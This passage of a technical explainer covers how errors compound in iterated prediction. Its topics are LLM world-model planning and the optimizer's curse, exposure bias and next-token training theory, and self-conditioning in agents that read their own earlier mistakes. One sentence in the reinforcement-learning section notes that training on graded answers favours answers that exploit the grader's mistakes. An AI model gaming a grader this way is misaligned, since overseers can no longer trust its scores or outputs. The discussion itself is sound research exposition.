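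In another test, Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the real next board. Two fine-tuned models still predicted a different board in 52% and 60% of these cases when they weren't given the other players' orders. Ni and colleagues suggest that these false differences may arise because the model fills in the rivals' orders differently for each alternative. An alternative can then look good because the model has paired it with weak play by the rivals.

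A simulator can also be too optimistic without any selection. In a separate test, a fixed policy played ten rounds of a game simulated by a language model, which also had to supply the rivals' moves. The policy kept at least its initial territory in 82.8% of the simulated games. When Ni and colleagues replayed the same orders in the real game, it did so in 41.2%.

Longer plans seem harder for language models, though it is unclear how much of this is due to length. *R-WOM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models, all now well behind the best, on tasks involving websites and desktop software. When the models had to pick which of two pages would follow an action, they were right 77% to 86% of the time, but when they had to write out a whole procedure, 50% to 65% of their plans matched the documented one, as judged by another language model.

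The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, since picking one of two pages is easier than writing a plan. There were also only 40 plans. When the models had relevant tutorials, their plans matched 85% to 95% of the time. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from not knowing the particular software rather than from errors that build up with each step.

### When looking ahead helps

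Agents often do better with lookahead even though the simulations are unreliable. WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model simulate the result of each candidate action on a web page and then rate it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4o, WebDreamer raised success on a set of web tasks from 26.0% to 37.0%. When Mei and colleagues ran it with three models on two other benchmarks, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. On a set of desktop tasks, it lowered success by 1.4 points for two models and raised it by 0.5 points for a third.

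WMA, another web agent from 2025, uses a model trained to predict how pages change. According to Chen and Chen's description of the work, agents chose much better when they saw the true outcome of each action, but simulations from a model without this training could be worse than no simulations.

To test what the simulations contribute, Chen and Chen used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each of 1,590 decision points, they attached a note to each of four candidate actions. When the notes contained the true next observation, three language models chose the best action 8 to 11 percentage points more often than with no notes. When the notes contained the model's own simulations, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.1 percentage points.

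The weakest of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. In one case the agent was standing at a garbage can and had to pick up a CD from it. The model simulated walking to the same garbage can and finding the CD, and this useless move then scored higher than picking the CD up.

Over whole games, however, simulations raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as high as true observations did (88.8%), even though two thirds of the objects the model expected to find were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each destination raised it to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that, when the agent has to choose, a simulation mostly restates what the agent already knows, which is useful when the relevant fact is buried in a long history.

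The results for Gemma-4-31B are less encouraging. Simulations raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it reached 77.6% when it acted without rating any candidates.

Simulations can help more when they contain knowledge that the agent lacks. At single decisions, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 5 points more often with Qwen's simulations. This may also explain some of the larger gains in *Imagine-then-Plan*, because Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their world model on transitions from the task environments. With this world model, an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 41.4% of ALFWorld tasks without any training of its own. The best comparable method, a tree search in which the language model acts as its own simulator, reached 28.6%. When they also trained the agent to use the lookahead, success rose to 88.6%, compared with 82.1% for the best alternative in their main comparison.

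The agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* decides at each step how far to look ahead, if at all. It imagines a single future and uses it to reconsider its next action, instead of choosing the best of many futures, so it is less prone to the optimizer's curse. Success peaked at three imagined steps, even though the imagined states became less accurate with each extra step. Mei and colleagues similarly found that WebDreamer stopped improving after about two steps, while their own tutorial-based method improved up to three.

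### Planning again and penalizing disagreement

Replanning after each real observation limits the damage from an overestimated plan. The robot would see that the door is locked and take another route, having wasted only part of a trip. But if the robot doesn't update its model after the observation, it will choose the door route again tomorrow.

In the Diplomacy experiment, the policy's imagined orders succeeded in 41.2% of real games, but it succeeded in 65.0% when it saw the real board every round. Observations helped much less in Singh's experiment. His planner carried out each plan in full before planning again, so the longer limit of 150 steps let it replan from its real position more often. The released version's success on far goals rose only from 12% to 14%, and the corrected version's from 20% to 26%.

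Another approach is to train several models and penalize plans on which they disagree. Suppose three models give plan A scores of 58, 60 and 62, and plan B scores of 40, 70 and 100. Plan B has the higher average, 70 against 60. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 58 for plan A and 40 for plan B, so the planner chooses A.

Penalizing disagreement between the models works if they make different mistakes, as they often do where data are scarce. If they all learned from records made before someone locked the door, they may all give the route through the door 90 points, leaving no disagreement to penalize. The penalty also lowers the scores of good plans that are unfamiliar.

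Combining models can help even without a penalty. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) combines several saved versions of a model when choosing a plan, which worked better than spending the same computation on one version. Combining versions cannot fix a badly chosen objective, however, and the agent acted on its plans only in short tasks where success was already near its maximum.

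A developer can also check whether a planner's predicted gain is large enough to remain after allowing for the model's errors. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) takes the predicted gain over always choosing one fixed action, then subtracts allowances for the model's error and for how far the planner's choices depart from the training data. The model passes if no fixed action is estimated to beat the planner by more than a set tolerance. If it fails, the separate terms indicate whether the cause is model error, unfamiliar choices or too small a predicted gain.

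### Predicting the outcome directly

A *value function* predicts the total reward an agent will collect from a given state onward if it follows a particular policy. Like a direct forecast, it skips the states in between. A planner can roll out a few steps and let the value function account for the rest:

$$\text{score} = \hat r_1 + \dots + \hat r_k + V(\hat s_k),$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the predicted reward at step $i$, $\hat s_k$ is the last imagined state and $V$ is the value function. A smaller $k$ means fewer fed-back predictions and more reliance on $V$.

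Whether direct prediction is more accurate than iterated prediction depends partly on whether the model was trained to predict the distant outcome. Ni and colleagues compared direct and iterated forecasts of whether prices on Polymarket, a betting market, would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours. With only one trader's orders as input, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right 59.0% of the time when it predicted directly and 57.0% when it iterated hour by hour. The iterated forecast was less accurate even though it received real data on trading activity every hour.

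For GPT-6-Luna, which Ni and colleagues did not fine-tune, iterating was much better than predicting directly, at 56.8% against 43.2%. When predicting directly, the model forecast no change in 34% of cases, but the price stayed the same in fewer than 4%.

Language-model agents can learn to state a value estimate in words. In *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model with 2 billion parameters writes a short forecast before acting and gives the probability that its plan will succeed. Training compares this probability with the final outcome. If the plan fails, the penalty is the square of the probability, so a forecast of 90% is penalised 0.81 and a forecast of 10% is penalised 0.01.

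The model averaged 50.6% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 48.7% for a version that predicted future states without stating a probability of success. Adding the probability accounts for only part of the gain, since the version that stated one averaged 49.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The rest came with a reward scheme that also graded the forecasts and used the stated probabilities to reward individual steps.

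Using a value function avoids feeding predicted states back into a model, but like any prediction tied to one policy, its estimates may be wrong once planning changes how the agent behaves. Many training methods include the function's estimate for the next state in the target, so errors can still compound during training. The planner also picks the option with the highest estimated value, which again exposes it to the optimizer's curse.

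*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured how much several planners that combine rollouts with a value function overestimated their return in a simulated navigation task. Every planner predicted about 2 points more return than it received with ten-step plans, and 2.4 to 2.6 points more with 30-step plans. Some overestimation was expected, because the training method fits the value function to the better outcomes in the data. The excess was similar whether the planner improved its plans by following gradients or by sampling, so there was no sign that either kind exploited the model's errors more. If the excess is the same for every candidate plan, the planner still chooses the right one, but anyone who relies on the predicted return will expect too much.

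## Text generation as iterated prediction

A planner can stop a rollout early and use a value function to estimate the value of the rest, but a language model has to generate its whole answer. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 one-step predictions, and every prediction after the first is based partly on tokens the model has already generated.

If $x$ is the prompt and $a_1,\dots,a_H$ are the tokens of a text, then

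$$p(a_1,\dots,a_H\mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}p(a_h\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}).$$

This identity holds for any distribution over texts, so splitting a text into one-token predictions loses nothing in itself. Next-token training fits the factors on the right by raising the log probability of each token in real texts. These log probabilities sum to the log probability of the whole text, so next-token training is also maximum-likelihood training on entire texts. The model then generates text by sampling from the factors one after another.

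Unlike the temperature forecaster, who fed back an average and predicted from one reading, a language model feeds back a random draw and predicts from every earlier token in its context. In the noisy-instrument example, a few extra readings removed most of the bias, so missing lags are probably not a language model's main problem. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, name other sources of misspecification, such as fitting a model of limited capacity to all the text on the internet, or training a small model to imitate a much larger one.

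### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

Exposure bias was a concern in robotics before it was one in text generation. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Next-token training is a special case in which the expert is whoever wrote the text, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the loss from small copying errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action in 0.1% of the states the expert visits, each step is worth one point, and a single mistake loses every later point. By the calculation used for the quadratic limit on rollouts, the imitator may lose up to 5 of 100 points over 100 steps, and up to 500 of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) report in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this limit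 on the imitator's loss is tight even in a problem with three states.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, from 2011. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. The learner's total loss then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided that mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues measure recoverability by the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This loss is small when a car drifts toward the edge of its lane, but it is all the remaining reward when a car drives off a cliff.

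Samy Bengio and colleagues applied a similar idea to text in 2015 with scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the real earlier tokens during training with tokens drawn from the model. But they had no expert to label the altered text, so the target was still the next token of the original. This causes the same problem as the coin in Talvitie's rollouts. Suppose a corpus contains only "heads heads" and "tails tails", equally often. If training replaces the first token with the model's own draw half the time, the second token matches the first in only 75% of the examples. The model therefore learns to write mixed pairs a quarter of the time, whereas ordinary next-token training would produce none.

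Ferenc Huszár criticized scheduled sampling on these grounds in the same year. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether exposure bias matters in practice and whether changing the training objective helps.

### LeCun's argument

In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to fail for long outputs. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and the text can't return, then an output of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$.

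| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the error rate is the same for every token of every text. The exact probability is the product of the terms $1-e_h$, where $e_h$ is the chance that token $h$ is wrong given that all earlier tokens are correct. Suppose the model makes errors only on the 10% of prompts that it doesn't understand, and gets one token in ten wrong there. Its average error rate is 1%, and the other 90% of outputs are flawless at any length. With a constant error rate of 1%, only 0.004% of outputs would be flawless at 1,000 tokens.

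The error rate may also fall as a text goes on, for instance once the main idea of a proof is in place and the rest is routine. If the chances $e_h$ add up to 0.1 over the whole output, at least 90% of outputs are correct, however long they are. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on the error rate staying above some fixed level even in texts that are correct so far. Independence between tokens would guarantee this, but generating one token at a time does not.

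Recovery matters even more when only the final answer counts. Suppose a text that is on track goes off track with probability $e$ at each token, and a text that is off track returns with probability $r$. After many tokens, the share of texts on track settles at $r/(e+r)$. If $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%, about 91% of texts are on track, whether after 1,000 tokens or a million. If texts can't return, the share falls to zero. Both cases occur in practice. A model that notices a slip in a draft calculation can redo it before answering, but a false sentence the reader has already seen stays false. Errors can also make later errors more likely, which is a problem for agents that read their own records.

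Long mathematical arguments are a severe test because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced AI-generated algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, place the refutations among a "recent flood of AI-based mathematical breakthroughs". Such results would be unlikely if the systems made errors at a substantial, constant rate and never recovered from them, but the systems may still make frequent errors that they catch and discard.

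### When the model class contains the truth

LeCun's formula treats $e$ as given, but training determines how large the errors are, and the length of the training texts affects this. To follow the theory, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions over whole texts are. The usual choice is the *Hellinger distance*. For every possible text, take the square root of its probability under each distribution, subtract one root from the other, and square the result. The sum over all texts is the squared Hellinger distance:

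$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\text{texts}}\left(\sqrt{P(\text{text})}-\sqrt{Q(\text{text})}\right)^2.$$

$D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. If a judge scores each text between 0 and 1, the average scores under the two distributions differ by at most $D$.

Suppose the true source writes fair coin flips and a model gives heads a 51% chance. The squared distance between the two is 0.0001 for one flip, 0.01 for 100 flips and 0.79 for 10,000. Tiny errors per token therefore add up over a long text, but they also become easier to detect. No one could tell the two sources apart from a single flip, but 10,000 flips from the model contain about 100 extra heads, twice the standard deviation. Log loss adds up the evidence from all the tokens, so training on long texts can reject a model whose errors matter only in long texts.

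Foster and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. If the true distribution is one of the candidates that training can choose, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{n},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidate models and $n$ is the number of training texts. The length $H$ does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 texts and 99% confidence, the squared distance is at most 0.0037. The average score is then at most 6 points out of 100 below that of the true source, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. A million candidates is far too few to describe a language model, but a larger class changes only the logarithm. The quadratic limit looked worse partly because its analysis counted wrong actions, and that count doesn't use the extra information in a longer record.

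The guarantee requires candidates to share parameters across positions, as language models do, because with separate parameters for every position the logarithm of $M$ grows with length. It also requires the score to stay within a fixed range. Foster and colleagues prove that if each token can add a point to the score and the expert acts partly at random, the number of training runs needed can still grow with the square of the length. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the true distribution of human text is among the candidates, which is the most doubtful condition for language models.

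Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by training imitators with log loss on recordings of expert policies for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of the runs and scaled the reward to match. The gap between imitator and expert didn't depend on length for the robot, and it narrowed slightly as runs got longer for the game. In simplified experiments with text-generating transformers, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

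### When it does not

Without that condition, the guarantee fails no matter how much data is available. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in some cases the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the truth, while next-token training selects one whose squared distance is about $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a constant limit. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, that is roughly 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants. The *approximation factor* is the number that multiplies the best candidate's squared error. It applies to whole texts, unlike the amplification factor, which applies to a single step.

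One of their proofs uses an example that is easy to put into numbers. A source answers almost every prompt with a row of a's. One prompt in 10,000 is rare, and the source answers it with a row of b's. Another 7% of prompts carry a mark, which makes no difference to the answer. Training can choose between two models:

- Model A is perfect except on rare prompts, where it picks a or b at random for each token.
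- Model B is perfect except on marked prompts, where it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

Model A fails on 0.01% of prompts and Model B on 1.4%, so A is clearly the better model. Training selects A when answers are 100 tokens long, but it selects B when they are 1,000 tokens long, and the switch happens at about 225 tokens. On each prompt where A fails, it has a log loss of 0.69 per token, which adds up to 693 over 1,000 tokens. Averaged over all prompts, A's loss is then 0.069, while B's is 0.016 because B incurs loss only on the first token.

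The damage can also grow with length. With 1,000 tokens, training would still favor B even if marked prompts made up 31% of the total, and B would then fail 620 times as often as A. With 2,000 tokens, these figures rise to 62% and 1,240 times.

Nothing in this example depends on errors feeding into later predictions, and Jiang and colleagues show the same effect in an even simpler setting. Their model has a single adjustable number. One prompt in 10,000 calls for 10,000 ones in a row, and every other prompt calls for 10,000 fair coin flips. Raising the number makes ones much likelier on the rare prompt and very slightly likelier on the rest. Training raises it as far as it can go, at which point each flip on an ordinary prompt has a 50.25% chance of being a one. That raises the expected count of ones by 25, or half a standard deviation. The squared distance from the true distribution is about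 0.06, whereas leaving the number at zero would have kept it below 0.0002. The error arises because log loss lets a few badly fitted long texts outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Exposure bias can't be the cause, since no token depends on an earlier one.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a barrier for a much wider family of methods, including those that minimize a sum of separate losses, one for each token position. For some problems, every such method has an approximation factor at least proportional to $H$, even with unlimited data. This theorem is weak evidence of practical harm, because in the problems that prove it, the best candidate's squared error is $2^{-H}$. For 100 tokens that is about $10^{-30}$, and an error a hundred times larger is still negligible. The theorem also has most force when each position has its own parameters, which isn't how language models work. The examples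 with log loss are better evidence, because their errors are large enough to matter.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure error. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole texts, which is what log loss minimizes. The approximation factor then stays close to 1 at any length, and only the error from limited data grows with $H$. They call the growth in the approximation factor that Rohatgi and colleagues found a "metric-induced artifact".

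The mathematics is sound, but I would not call the growth an artifact in the example above.

Model B has a lower KL divergence than Model A (0.016 against 0.069), so it is the better choice for compressing text. But it gives 140 times as many wrong answers, so A is better for someone who wants correct answers. A small KL divergence guarantees a small Hellinger distance, so training is safe if some candidate has a small KL divergence. However, the KL divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so even an average of 0.0001 per token adds up to 1 over 10,000 tokens.

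In the noisy-instrument example, one-step training likewise chose a poor factor for forecasting five steps ahead. In both cases, training selects the wrong candidate even with unlimited data because the training loss differs from what the user wants. The analogy is limited, since the economic forecast goes wrong because the forecaster applies the factor five times, whereas the coin model goes wrong without any feedback. The forecaster's excess error also faded at long horizons, while the worst-case error for text grows until the output is about as wrong as it can be.

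The economist's remedy, direct forecasting, doesn't work for text generation either. In the economist's example it needs one new coefficient per horizon, but a direct prediction of a ten-token text, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has to spread its probability over about $10^{47}$ possible texts.

### What it would cost to avoid the growth

The training data contain enough information to choose Model A. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidates in pairs. Each training text gets a score between −1 and 1, depending on which candidate makes the whole text more probable. The method selects the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. In the example, each rare prompt adds a full point for B, but these prompts are so few that they contribute only 0.0001 per text on average. Each marked prompt adds 0.056 points for A, which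 contributes 0.0039 per text on average. The method selects Model A at any length because no text can count for more than one point.

In general, this method's approximation factor is a constant that doesn't depend on $H$. But the method has to search for the best candidate and its strongest rival at the same time, which is impractical for large model classes.

Intermediate methods exist for a simple class of models that choose between two tokens using a weighted sum of fixed features. Rohatgi and colleagues learn the joint distribution of $K$ tokens at a time, which lowers the factor from $H$ to about $H/K$ but requires computation that rises steeply with $K$. They left open whether an efficient method could reduce the factor to a smaller power of $H$. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed that one could, with an algorithm whose factor is at most about $\sqrt H$. For 10,000 tokens,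 that is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The algorithm gives less weight to whole texts that would otherwise influence the model too much, so it doesn't minimize a simple sum of token losses. Nobody has shown that it works for neural networks.

An efficient method probably can't eliminate the growth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor much smaller than every fixed power of $H$, assuming that a problem called *learning parity with noise* is hard. In this problem, the solver has to find a secret subset of $n$ switches. For each random setting of the switches, the solver is told whether an odd number of the secret ones is on, but a fixed share of the answers, say a quarter, are false. If all the answers were true, the solver could find the subset with ordinary algebra.

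When some answers are false, the fastest known algorithm dates from 2003 and takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). Rohatgi and colleagues assume that every algorithm needs time $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$, so the exponent can be smaller than $n$, but not by a fixed power of $n$. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes the problem's hardness as a foundational assumption in cryptography. Earlier attempts to derive this hardness from more basic assumptions work only when almost half of the answers are false. At lower noise, the main evidence for it is that no one has found a fast algorithm.

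The AI-generated results of 2026 don't seem to weaken this assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a different problem, 3SAT, for which Brunner and colleagues give the new running time as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. That exponent is smaller than $n$, but again not by a fixed power. The 2003 algorithm for noisy parity already has a slightly smaller exponent than this, so a similar speed-up for noisy parity would not contradict Rohatgi and colleagues' assumption. The cryptographic results Anthropic released at the end of November concern lattice problems (Martin 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*), not noisy parity.

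Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit without the noisy-parity assumption. No efficient method that returns a model from the class can do substantially better than $\sqrt H$ in every dimension, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP, including 3SAT. The new 3SAT algorithms are far too slow to count as efficient. If either assumption is false, better training methods might exist, but the failures of ordinary next-token training would remain, because the proofs of those failures use no such assumption.

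### Predicting several tokens at once

In *multi-token prediction*, a model has extra outputs that predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead from the same real text. Each extra output is a direct forecast. Developers can choose to use these outputs only during training, to add a multi-step loss, and still have the model generate one token at a time.

They can also use the extra outputs to write several tokens at once, but separate direct forecasts may not fit together. If a sentence can continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each equally likely, a model that draws the two words separately writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter. The chunks of Rohatgi and colleagues avoid this by describing the joint distribution of the $K$ tokens, which takes a lot of computation. Alternatively, the one-step model can check the proposed tokens and reject those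 that don't fit. With a suitable rejection rule, the output has exactly the same distribution as the one-step model's, so the method saves time without changing the long-range errors.

*Diffusion language models* start with every token hidden and fill in some of them in each round, in any order. If a model generates a 1,000-token text in 50 rounds of 20 tokens, every round after the first takes in the model's own output. That makes 49 such rounds, compared with 999 such steps for an ordinary model. The model predicts directly within each round, where its predictions can clash like the two city names, and iterates from one round to the next. More rounds mean fewer clashes and more feedback, so the number of rounds has much the same role as the length of the jumps in a world model.

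Diffusion doesn't remove exposure bias, because the model usually trains on real texts with some tokens hidden, but during generation it relies on tokens it filled in itself. Some versions can recover from a mistake by hiding the token again and replacing it, while an ordinary model can only add a correction later in the text.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning keeps the one-step model and changes the loss. The model writes complete answers, a scoring program or another model grades them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers. For text, this is the closest equivalent to choosing a one-step coefficient by its error several steps ahead. It also removes the exposure bias of teacher forcing, since the model trains on its own outputs.

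Model A gets the whole answer right 99.99% of the time and Model B 98.6%, so training on whole-answer correctness would favor A at any length. But this training needs a reliable grader, because it also favors answers that exploit the grader's mistakes, much as a planner favors plans that its world model overrates.

*Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each position. This is DAgger with a language model as the expert. The student is still a one-step model with a one-step loss, and only the texts it trains on have changed.

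The teacher also fixes the flaw in scheduled sampling. If the student writes "heads" where the original text had "tails", the teacher predicts from the student's text and gives "heads" again. The gain may be smaller than this suggests, however. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert is among the candidates, querying it interactively brings no improvement in general over log-loss training on recordings without further assumptions about the class of candidates. Their result doesn't cover a small student that can't fully match its teacher, though the barrier for token-by-token methods also applies to some interactive methods.

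When the teacher's probabilities are available, another remedy is to average the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a whole text, and use the logarithm of that average as the training objective, as Rohatgi and colleagues do. No text, however long, can then add more than $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the student's loss. In the example, Model A's loss falls from 0.069 to 0.00007 and Model B's from 0.016 to 0.007, so training selects A. The approximation factor is again a constant, but the method is computationally inefficient even for the simple linear models. Averaging the probabilities token by token is closer to current practice, but the factor still grows roughly in proportion to length.

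## Agents that read their own earlier errors

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of error. In a long task, self-conditioning may make errors more likely once an agent has made some, because a language model tends to continue the pattern of the text so far. A model that has written 50 correct answers will probably write another, but it may be more likely to make an error if those 50 answers were wrong.

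### A running sum with an edited history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. Because the model is given both the knowledge and the plan, it can fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

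Nearly all the models tested from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Two likely reasons for the decline are that language models become less reliable as their context grows, whatever it contains, and that the context fills up with the model's own mistakes. Both happen at once in an ordinary run.

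To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past replies. They kept the usual format, chose what share of the replies would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100, so every history was equally long. If the model is less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after an entirely correct history, the length of the context is the cause. Any further drop when some earlier replies are wrong is due to the errors.

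Both effects appeared. After a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Larger models were less affected by length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect after a correct history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose, and the researchers conclude that self-conditioning increases with model size. They suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when the prompt contains good examples but hurts when it contains mistakes.

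Self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely after an agent's first one, but it can't explain the first, since there are no earlier mistakes to read. It therefore doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run, and it can't be why Qwen3-32B usually made a mistake within 15 turns. It matters most in tasks where an agent can make a few errors and still succeed.

### Remedies in the running-sum task

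Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each reply. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning trains these models to get answers right, which may weaken their habit of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh.

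The reasoning itself didn't refer to earlier totals. A model that really doesn't use its earlier totals has to add up all the words again from the start, which would make its answer more like a direct forecast than an iterated one.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not stop the Gemma3 models from losing accuracy when the researchers put errors into a history of worked answers. This test is harder to interpret, though, because a worked answer can go wrong in several places.

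Prompting models to recheck their previous total before each turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks quickly filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. The prompt made almost no difference for the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

Removing older turns worked better, and the fewer turns Gemma3-12B had in its context, the longer it kept going. But this shortens the context as well as removing errors, and either change may explain the gain. Removing old turns also suits the running-sum task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In a software project, the early turns may contain a requirement that the agent still has to meet.

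### Separating errors from difficulty

The steps in a long real-world task vary in difficulty and several plans may work, so a model that scores well on the running sum may still fail at such a task. Sinha and colleagues therefore read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that self-conditioning, or something like it, was involved in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for assistants that can use tools). One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough. An agent may repeat a failing action because it has no better idea, and would do so even if it couldn't see its earlier attempts.

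Error rates in ordinary logs can mislead in a similar way. In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of error at each step, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. No step affects any other. In the pooled logs, a step fails 28% of the time after a failed step and 14% of the time after a successful one. This difference comes entirely from task difficulty, but an analyst could mistake it for evidence that errors cause more errors.

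*The Cost of Failure* (November 2026) includes this kind of comparison and an experiment that avoids that comparison's problem. The table shows how often agents completed ALFWorld tasks with and without making an execution error, such as an action the game rejected.

| Model | Success without errors | Success with errors | Share of runs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.5% | 33.3% | 9.4% |
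| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.1% | 27.8% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.2% | 42.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.1% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Advanced closed models thus show the same association as a small open one, though all four are now well behind the best models. Task difficulty could explain much of the association, since agents make more errors on harder tasks and are less likely to complete them anyway.

The researchers stopped ALFWorld runs partway and inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, into the record. The agent then continued from the same point in the game with the same number of actions left. In comparison runs, they inserted harmless turns of the same length.

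Inserting one failure a quarter of the way through a run lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, while inserting one harmless turn lowered it by 0.9. Three failures lowered it by 8.2 points, and three harmless turns by 5.6. Across all the settings, failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than harmless text did, and this difference is the effect of the errors themselves.

The extra loss was 3.8 points for one failure, 1.9 for two and 2.6 for three, so it didn't grow steadily with the number of failures. These losses are small compared with the gaps of 17 to 50 points in the table. Some natural runs contain many more than three failures, but difficulty probably explains most of the gap.

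### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Thinking worked in the running-sum task, but it doesn't work in every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions written by other models. They prompted the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on ten of the harder problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

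| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

On three other sets of contest problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4. Qwen3-32B lost far more, although thinking models from the same family were unaffected by their earlier errors in the running-sum task. A likely reason is that a draft contains a whole argument about the problem the model is trying to solve, whereas an old total is only a number from an earlier turn.

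Models usually didn't regain their accuracy when told that the draft was wrong. Some recovered when they spotted the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly after correctly rejecting the draft. A model can reject a draft and still follow part of its approach. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft were.

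The drafts in these tests came from other models. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, and its accuracy gradually fell. When it instead wrote independent answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose.

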